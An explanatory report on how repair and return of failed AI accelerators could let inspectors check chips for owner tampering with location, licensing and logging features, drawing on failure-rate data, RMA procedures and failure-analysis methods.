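# Using hardware repair and chip returns to inspect AI accelerators for tampering

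## What would inspectors be looking for, and why look at chips that are already being replaced?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100, together with its memory and package. Data centers run thousands of accelerators, and some of them fail. Technicians replace the failed unit and send it back to the supplier, usually under a return merchandise authorization (RMA), the supplier's agreement to take the part back. The replaceable unit may be a single accelerator module or a board that holds several. The path from the rack to the supplier, called the return flow, exists for commercial rather than regulatory reasons.

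The United States restricts where the most capable AI accelerators may be sent, and researchers have proposed agreements between countries on how they may be used. If such rules come to depend on security features inside the chips, inspectors will need physical access to chips to check that owners haven't tampered with those features. Removing a working accelerator interrupts its computation, but a failed one has to come out anyway. Inspectors might therefore be able to do some of their checks on chips that are being repaired or replaced.

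### Why rules may depend on the chip itself

Rules on AI could target data, algorithms, people or hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) favors hardware because data and algorithms are easy to copy, while an accelerator is a physical object from a supply chain that a few companies dominate. But a regulator can't tell what accelerators are being used for by counting them or looking at the racks. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that training a model for a beneficial purpose takes the same machines as training one for criminal misuse, and that the two differ at most in the code and the data.

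So the proposals rely on features on the chip. Location checks are probably the closest to general use. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies using a secret key that only it holds, and the round-trip time limits how far the chip can be from the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia is developing a version of this. It also reports that the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on exported advanced chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

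Other features are further off. O'Gara and colleagues describe licensing, in which a meter on the chip tracks how much computing it does, and the chip slows down or stops once its license runs out. Shavit proposes that the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, freeze the processor at random moments and record a fingerprint of the model weights in memory at that point. An inspector could later ask the owner to account for the training run that produced those weights.

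A governed chip is an accelerator that is subject to rules on its location or use and has features that enforce some of those rules or record whether they are followed. Many of these features rely on attestation, a cryptographic proof of a working chip's identity and the firmware it runs.

### What an owner with a workbench can do

Chips are vulnerable to tampering because the operator, the organization that runs the data center and is under inspection, has them all year. The inspector, who may be a government, an international body, an accredited auditor or the manufacturer acting for one of them, rarely sees them. Shavit takes it as agreed among hardware-security specialists that unlimited physical access lets an attacker undermine both attestation and the mechanism that makes a chip accept only signed firmware.

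Tampering means physical or firmware changes that disable or falsify the features above. An operator who extracts the secret key can have another machine answer the location server. One who runs unapproved firmware can leave out the random snapshots, and one who alters the meter gets more computation than the license allows.

Chip designers have had little reason to prepare for this kind of tampering. O'Gara and colleagues note that chip security has mostly protected users against outsiders, whereas here the users are the possible attackers. Much of the research on physical protection concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, which use far less power than the hundreds of watts an AI accelerator draws. Attackers' tools are also getting cheaper, including electron microscopes that can image a circuit and focused ion beams that can add or remove material on a finished chip. As chips grow more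 complex, it becomes harder for an attacker to find the security circuit and for an inspector to find what the attacker left behind.

### The cheat who wants to look honest

How much inspection can help depends on the kind of cheater. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", a party that may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. O'Gara and colleagues place this adversary on a scale from earlier work by Onni Aarne and co-authors. In minimally adversarial settings, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In covertly adversarial settings, they will spend a good deal but still want to avoid discovery, and in openly adversarial ones, they spend heavily and do not care who finds out.

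Inspection after the fact is most useful against covert violators. An open violator can turn inspectors away, and remote attestation may already be enough to deter a timid one. A real chance of discovery changes what a covert violator is willing to risk, and it can't easily refuse inspection. Shavit compares this to a financial audit, where refusing to cooperate itself suggests guilt. He considers both governments overseeing domestic companies and states checking one another. For the latter he cites the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors check its missiles at random in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

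A party that makes an effort to look compliant will also choose carefully which chips an inspector gets to see. This matters a great deal when inspections rely on chips sent for repair.

### What happens in an inspection

Shavit argues for inspecting chips afterwards because most hardware attacks require physical damage that an attacker could hardly hide from a later examination, especially if the manufacturer has used tamper-evident packaging. His inspection has three steps.

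1. The inspector matches the chip's serial number, which manufacturers often burn into the chip, against the number requested. A match shows that this is the right chip and that the operator has not quietly resold it.
2. The inspector reads the logs and compares the weight fingerprints in them with the training runs that the operator has reported.
3. The inspector checks whether anyone has physically tampered with the logging mechanism, including the part that authenticates firmware.

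The steps depend on one another. A log is of little use if someone has altered the mechanism that wrote it, and finding the mechanism intact proves nothing if it belongs to the wrong chip. The tampering check is the main purpose of inspecting returned chips, but matching serial numbers is harder than it sounds. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment which alleges that smugglers put manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replica servers to get them past an inspection. Matching also requires a chip register, a list of governed chips by serial number with the owner, location and status of each.

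Firmware poses a different problem because an operator can change it back. Shavit mentions that an operator might install the required version only shortly before the inspection, and suggests having chips attest to their firmware at an earlier date.

Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors could examine the selected chips at the data center or have them shipped to a neutral site. A visit may be cheaper when one building holds several of the chips, but he expects security-conscious operators to prefer shipping, since it keeps inspectors out of the building and lets the operator remove sensitive parts such as storage beforehand. Chips returned for repair or replacement already make a similar trip.

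*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a similar practice, drawn from arms control. In an appendix that Baker says is an illustration and not a policy suggestion, states commit to keeping certain design features on their AI chips, including a unique identifier, and to reporting where the chips are. Inspectors check the first commitment through "tampering detection inspections", in which they name a random sample of chips by identifier, get access to them from the data center, and verify that nobody has tampered with them. They would also inspect chips at storage facilities, including soon after production, and there would be video surveillance in storage, in data centers and in transit. Inspections would often come at short notice and at random times, partly to prevent cover-ups.

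Inspectors would be looking for large-scale tampering. Baker's stated goal is to verify that "not many" chips lack the required features, and random sampling finds violations quickly only when a fair share of the chips are bad. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues write that random inspection might considerably constrain cheating that requires physical changes to a broad array of hardware. But they consider inspection after manufacture hopeless as a safeguard if a single modified chip could compromise the larger system, for instance by giving an outsider a way into a cluster full of unencrypted data.

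Inspecting every AI chip quickly is also infeasible, according to Harack and colleagues, who put the worldwide total in the millions. A sampling program can instead offer a detection probability, the chance that a round of inspection finds at least one tampered chip if any exist.

### How thorough can the physical check be?

O'Gara and colleagues think on-site inspection, perhaps with cameras and seals, could go some way toward detecting tampering, but they see "clearly a limit to how thorough such inspections could be". They would prefer hardware that prevents the attack, which would also reduce the need to trust everyone who can touch it. They define tamper-proof measures as those that defeat any relevant attacker within that attacker's budget, and tamper-resistant measures as those that make attacks too expensive for only some attackers. Tamper-evident measures don't prevent attacks, but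 they let an inspector detect one quickly and cheaply.

A technical reason for the doubt, according to Harack and colleagues, is that no known technique can image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading-edge chip without destroying it. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so a state could take dozens apart, find nothing, and still have no guarantee that the next one hasn't been tampered with.

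This is compatible with Shavit's claim because the two concern different tasks. Proving that a chip contains the approved design and nothing else is very hard. Shavit's argument only requires noticing that somebody has opened a package and altered what was inside, which is easier. A backdoor added at the factory would leave no signs of such tampering, and he treats collusion between chipmaker and operator as an additional problem. Even for the easier task, his claim that most attacks leave marks rests on reasoning about how such attacks work, not on a measured detection rate for AI accelerators.

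Preventing tampering has its own problems. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that a protective enclosure might keep technicians from maintaining the chips and dealing with hardware failures. An enclosure that reacts to intrusion, say by deleting the chip's keys, can also raise false alarms, and even a low rate would be a nuisance across thousands of chips. Manufacturers have also already sold many accelerators without any such protection. Harack and colleagues consider both tamper resistance and tamper evidence very difficult to achieve against a state that will spend serious time and money on the attack. Until someone shows that an enclosure can withstand such an attacker, there is a case for opening some chips to inspect them.

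### Two ways to use the repair traffic

Avellar and Grunewald observe that data centers already have routines for replacing chips that fail or need maintenance. Inspectors could use those routines in two ways, which are easy to confuse but have very different value as evidence.

One option is to examine declared failures, the chips that the operator reports as faulty and offers for replacement. These chips are leaving the rack anyway, so examining them loses the operator almost no computing time beyond what the fault already has. However, the operator decides which chips to report as faulty.

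The other option is for technicians to swap out chips that the inspector picks, including healthy ones, using the same procedure and spares as for repairs. Each request then takes a working accelerator out of service until the replacement is installed, so the saving is smaller, but the operator no longer controls which chips are inspected.

This difference in control is most of what matters against a covert adversary. An operator who has tampered with some chips can keep them out of the pile of declared failures, and the pile will then look clean whatever the state of the rest. This is selection bias, in which the chips examined differ systematically from the chips they are meant to represent. When the inspector draws the serial numbers, the operator has to hand over each chip drawn or explain why it cannot.

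In the closest published proposal, Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests, in which an inspector demands specific chips by serial number at short notice. They want to confirm that exported chips have not reached a prohibited country, so the check on arrival is mainly of identity, although they would treat evidence of tampering as grounds for further investigation. Shavit proposes sending randomly sampled chips to a neutral site for an examination that includes a check for tampering. Neither sets out in full a scheme in which a return request runs through the ordinary repair routine and ends in a tampering check. That combination is an inference from their work.

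Less published work supports examining chips that operators have declared failed. Harack and colleagues come closest, listing an operator's request to replace failed hardware among the occasions when inspectors might return to a data center after the first intensive round of checks. Those inspectors would be checking whether the equipment in the building still matches what the operator has declared, so they would focus on the replacement part, whereas examining declared failures requires the part being removed. There is no known trial of such an examination on AI accelerators.

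## How are failed accelerators replaced and returned, and how many are there?

The first sign of a failing accelerator is usually an error in a log. Most of these accelerators are Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs). When a GPU malfunctions, its driver, the software through which the server controls it, logs a numbered error called an XID code. The operator then carries out most of the tests and makes most of the decisions that determine whether the GPU is replaced. The supplier has little say until it receives a request to take the part back.

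### From the first error to the pulled unit

Large operators use software to make the first decision about which machines need repair. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a fleet of thousands of GPUs in which a program on every node (a server, often with four or eight GPUs) watches for faults without disturbing running jobs. When a check fails, the scheduler sends the node no new jobs until someone repairs it. The cluster software in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on training an open language model, tests each node just before a job starts by having its GPUs multiply two arrays of numbers. If the test fails, the software quarantines the node and moves the job elsewhere. Users can also quarantine a node by hand, which flags it for repair whatever the automatic check found, so a chip can enter the repair queue because a researcher finds it suspicious.

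Some defective chips pass the factory's tests and then compute wrongly in service. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) describe Google's experience with such chips in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*. On one widely used server platform, tests before deployment caught 12% of the machines with defective chips, and routine tests afterward caught 29%. Google found another 49% by following up suspicious events in its health-monitoring data, and checks inside users' own software found the remaining 10%. Proving that a chip is defective can take experts several months.

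A quarantined node often returns to work with the same chips. Nvidia's *GPU Node Triage*, a guide for data-center staff, matches each common XID code with an action. A frequent fault is a memory error too large for the chip's error correction to fix. The GPU can respond by replacing the faulty row of memory with a spare, which is called row remapping. Staff let the running jobs finish, then reset the GPU so that the change takes effect. If the GPU has "fallen off the bus" (the server can no longer reach it), they clear the node of work and report the fault to the system vendor, the company that built the server. The Beam operators escalate from a software reboot to a power cycle to a handoff to the vendor, depending on the fault, and use a two-strike rule for each health check to identify nodes that fail repeatedly.

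Before asking for a replacement, the operator also has to show that the accelerator, not the machine around it, is at fault. Nvidia's *RMA Process* (2023), which covers GPUs on plug-in boards, recommends checking the power cables and reseating the board, then trying a known good board in the same slot and, if possible, putting the suspect board in a different server to see whether the fault follows it. *GPU Hardware Failure*, a support page from the GPU server builder Exxact, gives similar advice because faulty motherboards, slots and power supplies often make a working GPU seem to have failed. By the time a chip leaves the building, the operator's staff may have handled it several times and moved it between servers. Those moves could look like discrepancies to an inspector working from an old rack map.

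The last test on site is Nvidia's field diagnostic, a program that exercises the processor, its data links and its whole memory. According to Nvidia's *RMA Policy*, this program determines whether a GPU qualifies for return, and for memory faults the thresholds are exact. A GPU qualifies once it sets a row-remapping failure flag and the diagnostic confirms it. Any of three events sets the flag:

- an uncorrectable error in a memory bank that has already had eight rows remapped;
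- an uncorrectable error in a row that the GPU has already remapped once;
- an uncorrectable error after 512 remappings across the whole GPU.

The small, fast memory on the processor has separate limits. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs can also switch to a spare memory channel if they have one, which keeps some chips in service that would otherwise be returned.

These rules base part of the return process on objective evidence, because the GPU stores the flag and management tools can read it. But the operator still chooses when to run the diagnostic and whether to file a request. Nvidia will also consider a board that passed the diagnostic if the customer supplies evidence that the failure follows the board.

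### Authorization, the spare and the supplier's bench

The return request creates the most useful records in the process. In its checklist, Nvidia asks for two log files, one with system data that the customer should collect immediately after the fault and one from the field diagnostic. If the board passed the diagnostic or couldn't run it, the customer also names the application that was running, describes the failure, and explains how often it happens and how to reproduce it. Nvidia also asks about known or obvious physical damage. It rejects failures that occur only when the customer has turned off memory error correction.

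Many operators bought their accelerators inside a server and deal with the server's maker rather than the accelerator's. Exxact's *RMA Workflow* lists what the company needs before anything is shipped, including the serial number, the warranty status, and the shipping and return addresses. Exxact and the customer also have to agree on whether the customer is sending a component, a stripped-down server or a full system. In a rented cloud cluster, the first report of a fault may come from a tenant who has never seen the hardware. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot GPU VMs* asks such customers for a list of suspect nodes, the output of health checks and details of recent changes. The cloud company then decides what to do with the machine.

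The supplier decides whether to authorize the return. Meanwhile, the operator can install a spare from its own stock or wait for a replacement. Hardware support contracts often include advance replacement, in which the supplier ships the new part before receiving the old one. Some suppliers also sell an option to keep failed parts, mainly for customers with confidential data on storage drives. Where such an option covers accelerators, the failed chip is never returned.

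Once the spare is in, the operator tests the node again. The Beam operators run a test of two to two and a half hours that stresses the GPUs, the central processor and the connections between them. *SIGMA* (2025), an account of a training system on newly introduced accelerators, reports that the average time to return a node to use fell from 55.54 hours to about 5 after full automation, assuming replacement resources were available immediately. With a spare in place, the operator has little reason to care how long the failed unit spends in shipping or testing, which helps an inspector who wants time to examine it.

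The supplier tests the unit when it arrives. Nvidia says it wants detailed evidence from customers so that it can reproduce the failure and find its root cause. But Mitra and colleagues write that most chips swapped at Google never get a full diagnosis because replacing them is cheaper. Google returns less than 10% of its detected defective chips for detailed analysis, and works with the vendor to choose the ones most likely to be informative.

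The supplier then repairs the unit, refurbishes it as a future spare or scraps it. This is a commercial decision, and Nvidia doesn't appear to publish how its data-center returns divide among the three. The decision matters to an inspector because a scrapped chip can be examined destructively, while a refurbished one may soon be running in another customer's rack.

### How often does the supplier find nothing wrong?

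A returned unit that passes the supplier's tests is classed as "no fault found." The best figure for how often this happens comes from chips that Google sent back for detailed analysis. Vendors could not reproduce any incorrect behavior in 36% of them. Another 29% failed tests that they had passed when new. In 28%, the vendor confirmed a defect that its tests had missed, and it had found a way to test for the defect in about two-thirds of those cases. The remaining 7% were damaged on the way from Google's environment to the vendor's, a share that Mitra and colleagues call unusually high.

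The 36% describes a small, hand-picked group of hard cases, and the study covers data-center processors of every type, so the figure is not a rate for all accelerator returns. A GPU that will not start is presumably much easier to confirm as faulty than one that occasionally gives a wrong answer. On the other hand, Google had already worked hard to show that these chips were bad, and a less careful operator might send back more healthy ones.

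The vendors' difficulties have several causes. For technical, logistical and legal reasons, they often can't run a customer's full workload, so they repeat their factory tests under a wider range of conditions, and a chip that failed only under the workload passes. Some faults are in the chip's design rather than the individual chip. When a system with many chips fails, the customer may not know which one caused the failure and may return working chips along with the faulty one.

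Server makers also receive returned units in which they find no fault. Exxact's *No Trouble Found RMA* counts 135 such support tickets but doesn't give the total number of returns, so a rate can't be calculated. The causes include loose cables, wrong settings, and faults that appear only after days of running. In some cases, reseating or transport seems to have fixed the problem before the unit arrived. If a unit passes testing, Exxact usually sends it back to the customer unchanged. Exxact's *A100* page mentions several Nvidia A100 data-center GPUs that customers believed were bad but that passed stress tests and were sent back.

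Some returned accelerators still work, although nobody has published a reliable figure for how many. A returned accelerator can also go back into service, so a chip register would have to record returns to service as well as removals.

### What do technicians actually swap?

A return may contain more than one accelerator because the replaceable unit varies by design. For plug-in boards, the unit is a single board with one GPU. Larger training servers typically have eight GPU modules on a shared baseboard, along with the switches that connect them. Technicians can replace one module if the server maker's service procedure allows it. If the procedure treats the whole assembly as one part, or the fault is in the baseboard, the return may include all eight GPUs even though most or all of them still work.

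Rack-scale systems connect chips more tightly. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 GPUs so they can work almost as one machine. The GPUs sit in 18 compute trays, each with two boards that hold one central processor and two GPUs apiece. Since the GPUs share a board with the processor, the smallest practical swap on site is probably a board with two GPUs or a tray with four. The rack stays in place but may need more testing afterward. The Beam operators run rack-level tests when they bring up clusters of the successor model, the GB300.

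Larger units would have one advantage for an inspector, because an operator that has to return a whole tray for one bad GPU also hands over three that it did not report as faulty. These three are not a random sample, since they shared a tray and its cooling with the failed chip, and the operator knows which tray it is sending. A count of failed GPUs will still understate the number of accelerators the supplier receives.

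### What the 0.45% figure counts

Public data on replacements are scarce. Avellar and Grunewald report that about 0.45% of 1,056 GPUs needed physical replacement each year. Their figure comes from *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed two and a half years of records from a single supercomputer, Delta, at the University of Illinois.

Delta's staff replaced four of its 448 A100s in 895 days because they would not start, and two of its 608 H100s in 146 days because of memory errors that row remapping could not repair. Together, the two groups were observed for about 1,340 GPU-years, so the replacement rate was 0.45% a year. The published rate is calculated correctly, but from only six replacements. If replacements occur independently and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.16% to 0.97% a year.

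The average also covers two generations that may differ. The annual rate was 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s, but that difference could easily be chance, because the H100 rate is based on only two replacements in under five months. However, Cui and colleagues found that uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on the H100s as on the A100s, which they attribute mainly to the H100's larger memory.

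The count leaves out the period when a new cluster has the most failures. Before Delta's A100 system opened for normal work, staff tested it extensively and replaced hardware. Serious GPU errors were about ten times as frequent during that period as they were later. In an earlier paper on the same machine, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) found uncorrectable double-bit memory errors on six of 848 GPUs and remapping failures on four, mostly during testing. They say staff probably replaced those GPUs afterward. The two groups may overlap, but testing may still have removed more chips than the following two and a half years of operation did.

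Delta may also put less strain on its chips than a commercial training cluster does. Its A100s were busy 51% of the time on average and its H100s 41%, and liquid cooling kept both at around 40°C. Its H100s are built into modules with a central processor, and Cui and colleagues warn that separate H100s may behave differently. The 0.45% is best read as the rate for one well-kept machine after its early failures were over.

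### Why an interruption is not a replacement

The best-known failure data come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 405B model in 2024 on up to 16,384 H100s. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a smaller cluster, cites Meta's total of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta's own report on the model blamed 148 of these on faulty GPUs. If each had led to the replacement of a different GPU, Meta would have replaced 0.9% of the GPUs in 54 days, or about 6.1% a year, which is more than 13 times Delta's rate.

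Most of the gap probably arises because the two studies count different things. An interruption means that a training job stopped, which can happen without lasting damage to the chip. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting jobs quickly, distinguishes "hardware-operable" failures, after which training can resume on the same GPUs without a reset or repair, from "fatal" ones, which require a replacement, a repair or just a reset. It attributes many interruptions to hardware-operable failures, and predicts that these will be more common on newer hardware because it is better at confining an error to one program. Interruptions could therefore increase without an increase in replacements.

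Delta logged 16,642 serious GPU errors during normal operation, but its staff replaced only six GPUs. In November 2024, an uncorrectable memory error on one H100 killed a user's job. The node was out of action for about 19 hours while staff cleared it and reset the GPU, and then it accepted jobs again. A count like Meta's would include this as an interruption, although no hardware went back to the supplier.

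One bad chip can also cause many failures before anyone removes it. In their earlier analysis of Delta, Cui and colleagues traced 99% of nearly 39,000 errors of one type to a single GPU. But training logs can miss replacements, because a GPU may fail while idle, or in a test before its first job, and go back to the supplier without interrupting training.

The rates below are calculated from the published counts, as if every event involved a different GPU. They are not predictions for other fleets.

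| Fleet | Event | Events | Per GPU per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, 448 A100s (Cui and colleagues) | GPU replaced | 4 in 895 days | 0.36% |
| Delta, 608 H100s (Cui and colleagues) | GPU replaced | 2 in 146 days | 0.82% |
| Llama 3 run, up to 16,384 H100s | Interruption blamed on a faulty GPU | 148 in 54 days | 6.1% |
| Llama 3 run, up to 16,384 H100s | Any unexpected interruption | 419 in 54 days | 17% |
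| 504-GPU cluster (*From Detection to Recovery*) | Any recorded failure | 17 in 55 days | 22% |

A small study of old hardware gives a rate at the low end. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) covers a year of continuous use of 128 second-hand V100s, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2017. The cluster had 58 incidents, and a restart or similar fix resolved 50 of them. The other eight required new parts, but only one of those parts was a GPU, or 0.8% a year. The paper's figure of 6.25% also includes failed central processors and network cards. "Hardware failure rates" can therefore overstate accelerator returns when they count other parts.

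*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw higher hardware failure rates in its AI clusters, at 2% to 5% a month, and that many of the failures needed vendor repair. These rates also don't separate accelerators from other hardware.

### The range for 100,000 chips

A fleet of 100,000 accelerators would need about 450 replacements a year at Delta's rate and about 6,100 at the Llama 3 rate, or between 9 and 117 failed chips a week. These figures only illustrate scale, because they aren't based on replacement counts from an operator of a fleet that size.

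Neither end of the range is a firm limit. The statistical uncertainty in Delta's six events alone would allow a number as low as 160, and a new fleet still going through its early failures could send back far more than 450. Meta separately listed 72 faults in the GPUs' main memory. Adding them would raise the upper figure to about 9,100, again on the unlikely assumption that every interruption led to a chip being replaced. The true number for a settled fleet is probably much nearer the bottom of the range, because only the low figures count replacements.

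Evidence from Google also suggests a modest number of replacements. Mitra and colleagues estimate that 0.5% of chips, whatever their type, are replaced over their lifetime because of manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. The estimate leaves out other causes, such as design bugs, so total replacements must be higher.

Manufacturers' financial reports are a limited guide to how many accelerators fail. Warranty Week (2026), a newsletter that collects warranty costs from these reports, puts AMD's claims at 0.69% of product sales in 2025, up from 0.43% the year before. TweakTown, using the same data, reports that Nvidia's rate rose from 0.17% in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.90% in the fourth, and that its claims for the year totaled $894 million, up from $81 million in 2024. These percentages are shares of revenue, not of chips, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia spent 1003 percent more on warranty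 claims in 2025* notes that the figures combine gaming cards and laptop chips with AI accelerators. The increase could reflect more failures or more expensive products.

The operators have better data. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta tracks a "hardware-swap rate" for its Nvidia and AMD fleets, separately from its training-failure rate. An inspector planning to use the return flow could ask for that rate, broken down by type of accelerator and replaceable unit. The size of the replaceable unit greatly affects how many accelerators are returned. If each of 450 failures a year led to the return of a four-GPU tray, the supplier would receive 1,800 accelerators, compared with 3,600 if each led to the return of an eight-GPU board.

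Avellar and Grunewald expect random return requests to add only a small fraction to the swaps that data centers already perform. Under the low estimate, that holds only if inspectors request very few chips. In a fleet of 100,000 chips with 450 ordinary replacements a year, requesting 1% of the chips annually would add 1,000 swaps and more than triple the technicians' swap workload.

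## What can an examination of a failed chip show, and how much disruption does it save?

An examiner with a failed accelerator can start with checks that take minutes and end with tests that destroy the chip. No published protocol for AI accelerators covers this whole range, so the sequence below combines practices from counterfeit detection, failure analysis and proposals for verifying AI agreements. The checks are ordered roughly from cheap to expensive.

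| Examination | What it can reveal | Must the chip work? | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number and labels | Whether this is the chip listed in the register | Only to read a number stored electronically | Yes |
| Package and seals | Broken seals, burns, signs of opening or repair | No | Yes |
| Firmware and logs | Unapproved firmware, missing or inconsistent records | Yes, at least in part | Yes, but unlocking it for tests can erase data |
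| X-ray and acoustic imaging | Added or missing parts, gaps, disturbed connections | No | Yes |
| Opening the package | Changes to the silicon and its wiring | No, though some tests need power | No |

### The outside of the package

The serial number is the quickest thing to check, but it is weak evidence if the chip is dead. A working chip can output the number stored inside it, ideally with a cryptographic signature. With a dead chip, the examiner has only the markings on the package and board, which somebody could have copied or moved.

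*Silicon Dating* (2020), a paper on counterfeit chips, explains that simple external tests detect manufacturing flaws typical of counterfeits but miss recycled chips, which are genuine parts built to the original specification. The tests would also fail to catch an operator who handed over a different genuine accelerator of the same model.

Seals can make tampering much easier to detect if the manufacturer fitted them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates checking chips for tampering as easy, provided they are already tamper-evident. Many accelerators are sold without such protection, and on those the examiner has to look for indirect signs, such as residue or solder that differs from factory work.

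Records of the chip's condition when it was new would help the examiner, who could otherwise compare it only with a typical unit of the same model. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which is designed to protect against the most capable attackers, recommends physically inspecting critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterward, with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. The standard is meant to help owners detect tampering by others, but an inspector could also use records from these inspections to look for tampering by the owner.

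### Firmware and logs

A chip that is no longer fit for commercial use may still run. Examiners can probably still get a firmware attestation and logs from a GPU that Nvidia takes back for memory errors, but not from every failed chip. Exxact's repair records include an H200 whose security processor, which handles secure startup, never registered as having finished booting. Such a chip may be unable to produce any attestation.

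Four of the six GPUs replaced on the Delta supercomputer would not start. That sample is tiny, but if the same share of 450 chips returned in a year were dead, about 300 examinations would produce no attestation. An examiner should record those as inconclusive, because counting them as clean would overstate how much of the fleet had been checked.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that attestation relies on the firmware to report on itself, so malicious firmware might pass by hiding its own changes. To rule that out, examiners may have to open the chip and scan the memory that holds its first startup code. Attestation should still catch less sophisticated changes.

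An operator could also restore the approved firmware before sending the chip away. Engineers call this gap "time of check versus time of use", and *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) treats it as a problem for every method of inspecting chips. A chip going into service could be altered after the check, but the examiner of a returned chip wants to know what it was doing for the past year, which its current firmware may not show. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a hardware counter that increases whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware and can never decrease. Restoring the approved version would not reset the count, though enough of the chip would have to work for the examiner to read it.

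The logs that operators already send with a return are useful, but they aren't independent evidence. Nvidia's system report comes from a script that the operator's staff run on their own server with full administrator rights, so a dishonest operator could edit the result. Records signed by the chip would be harder to alter. If the chip regularly sent these records to a server the inspector trusts, much of the evidence would also survive the chip's failure.

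The repair process itself could also destroy the logs. Rambus, a chip-security company, explains that factory test connections could expose a chip's secret keys, so they have to be disabled before the chip ships and securely re-enabled for failure analysis. *Device Life Cycle* describes how OpenTitan, an open design for a security chip, does this with a special state for returned devices. Entering that state requires an unlock code that is unique to the chip and controlled by the manufacturer. The hardware first erases the owner's stored data and code, the keys used in normal operation can never be re-created, and the chip can't go back into production.

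These rules protect the owner from a manufacturer that might try to impersonate it or read its secrets. Inspectors therefore need attestation done and the logs copied before anyone unlocks the chip. If the chip is too damaged for that, unlocking it may erase logs that nobody has read. Accelerators may follow different rules from OpenTitan's, so examiners would need to know the procedure for each model.

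Inspectors can also make electrical comparisons if a chip still runs. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes external tests that measure a chip's power use, frequency and electromagnetic emissions for signs of malicious circuitry. These tests cost less than detailed imaging and work across different manufacturers' designs. But a faulty chip could give unusual readings because of its fault, so the tests suit healthy chips better than most returned ones.

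### Imaging the chip and opening it

X-ray imaging and acoustic microscopy work on both working and failed chips without opening the package. In acoustic microscopy, ultrasound reflects off gaps between materials, which can reveal layers that have separated. According to Texas Instruments' *Failure analysis*, which describes how the chipmaker studies returned parts, its laboratories use both methods to look for assembly and molding problems before opening the package. An examiner could use the same images to look for an added part or signs that someone has opened and resealed the package.

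AI accelerators are hard to examine, however, because the examiner has to find a small change in a large and crowded object. Chambers (2024) notes in *Demand for AI Computing Will Shape FA Community* that the newest packages join two pieces of silicon, each about as large as chipmaking equipment can print (858 square millimeters). Image processing is at least getting faster. Nvidia's failure analysis laboratory cut the processing time for a 3D X-ray from 12 hours to five minutes by running it on GPUs.

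Ordinary X-ray images don't resolve individual transistors. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* reports that a more advanced method, X-ray ptychography, can map them without destroying the chip, but it relies on rare and powerful X-ray sources. Harack and colleagues know of no technique that can map all the transistors in a leading-edge chip without destroying it. Most laboratories have to open the package to examine the silicon in detail.

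After opening the chip, the examiners remove its layers one at a time by polishing or etching, and photograph each with an electron microscope. They compare the images with those of a "golden chip", one known to match the approved design. The deepest layers are the hardest to image. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that imaging the contact layer, where the wiring meets the transistors, costs 16 times as much as imaging a metal layer. The estimate is old, and chip features have shrunk since.

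A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests saving time by working on many copies at once, each stripped to a different layer, or by scanning only certain components, such as the security module. Using many copies makes sense for finding a flaw built into every chip of a model, but it is much less useful for finding tampering by an operator, which may affect only some chips. If one chip has an altered top layer and the examiner photographs only its bottom layer, the examiner will miss the alteration. Scanning the security module of each chip is better suited to finding operator tampering, but it could miss changes elsewhere on the chip.

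Failed chips have their greatest advantage in destructive testing. *Silicon Dating* notes that the most effective tests are often destructive, so examiners can use them on only a small sample and may miss a few bad chips in a large batch. Using chips that the supplier was going to scrap eases this constraint, since no working accelerator is lost. But a destroyed chip will never run again, so examining it is worth the effort only if the results are informative about other chips.

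### What a manufacturer's laboratory already does

Much of this work resembles ordinary failure analysis. Staff at Texas Instruments start with the part's history, including who handled it, the conditions in which it failed and how often similar parts have failed. They confirm the fault electrically, take acoustic and X-ray images, open the package and look for visible damage. If that doesn't explain the failure, they search for spots that give off unusual heat or light, then remove layers and probe the circuit until they find the defect. They write a report connecting the physical damage with the way the part failed.

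Nvidia has the equipment to do this for accelerators. Its laboratory uses X-ray imaging, electron microscopes, heat imaging and tiny electrical probes, and handles dozens of requests a week from across the company. A senior director there says it can explain why a board returned by a customer failed "in a few days". A laboratory of that size might manage 450 examinations a year, or about nine a week, if most stopped at the cheaper checks, but nine complete analyses every week would take up a large part of its capacity.

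Existing failure analysis can't serve as a tampering check on its own, though, because the analyst starts from a symptom and can stop once its cause is clear. Tampering may produce no symptom. For example, a burned-out power circuit could fully explain why a chip died, and the analyst would then have no reason to look for an altered license meter elsewhere in the package. Manufacturers also study only some of their returns in depth, as the Google figures showed.

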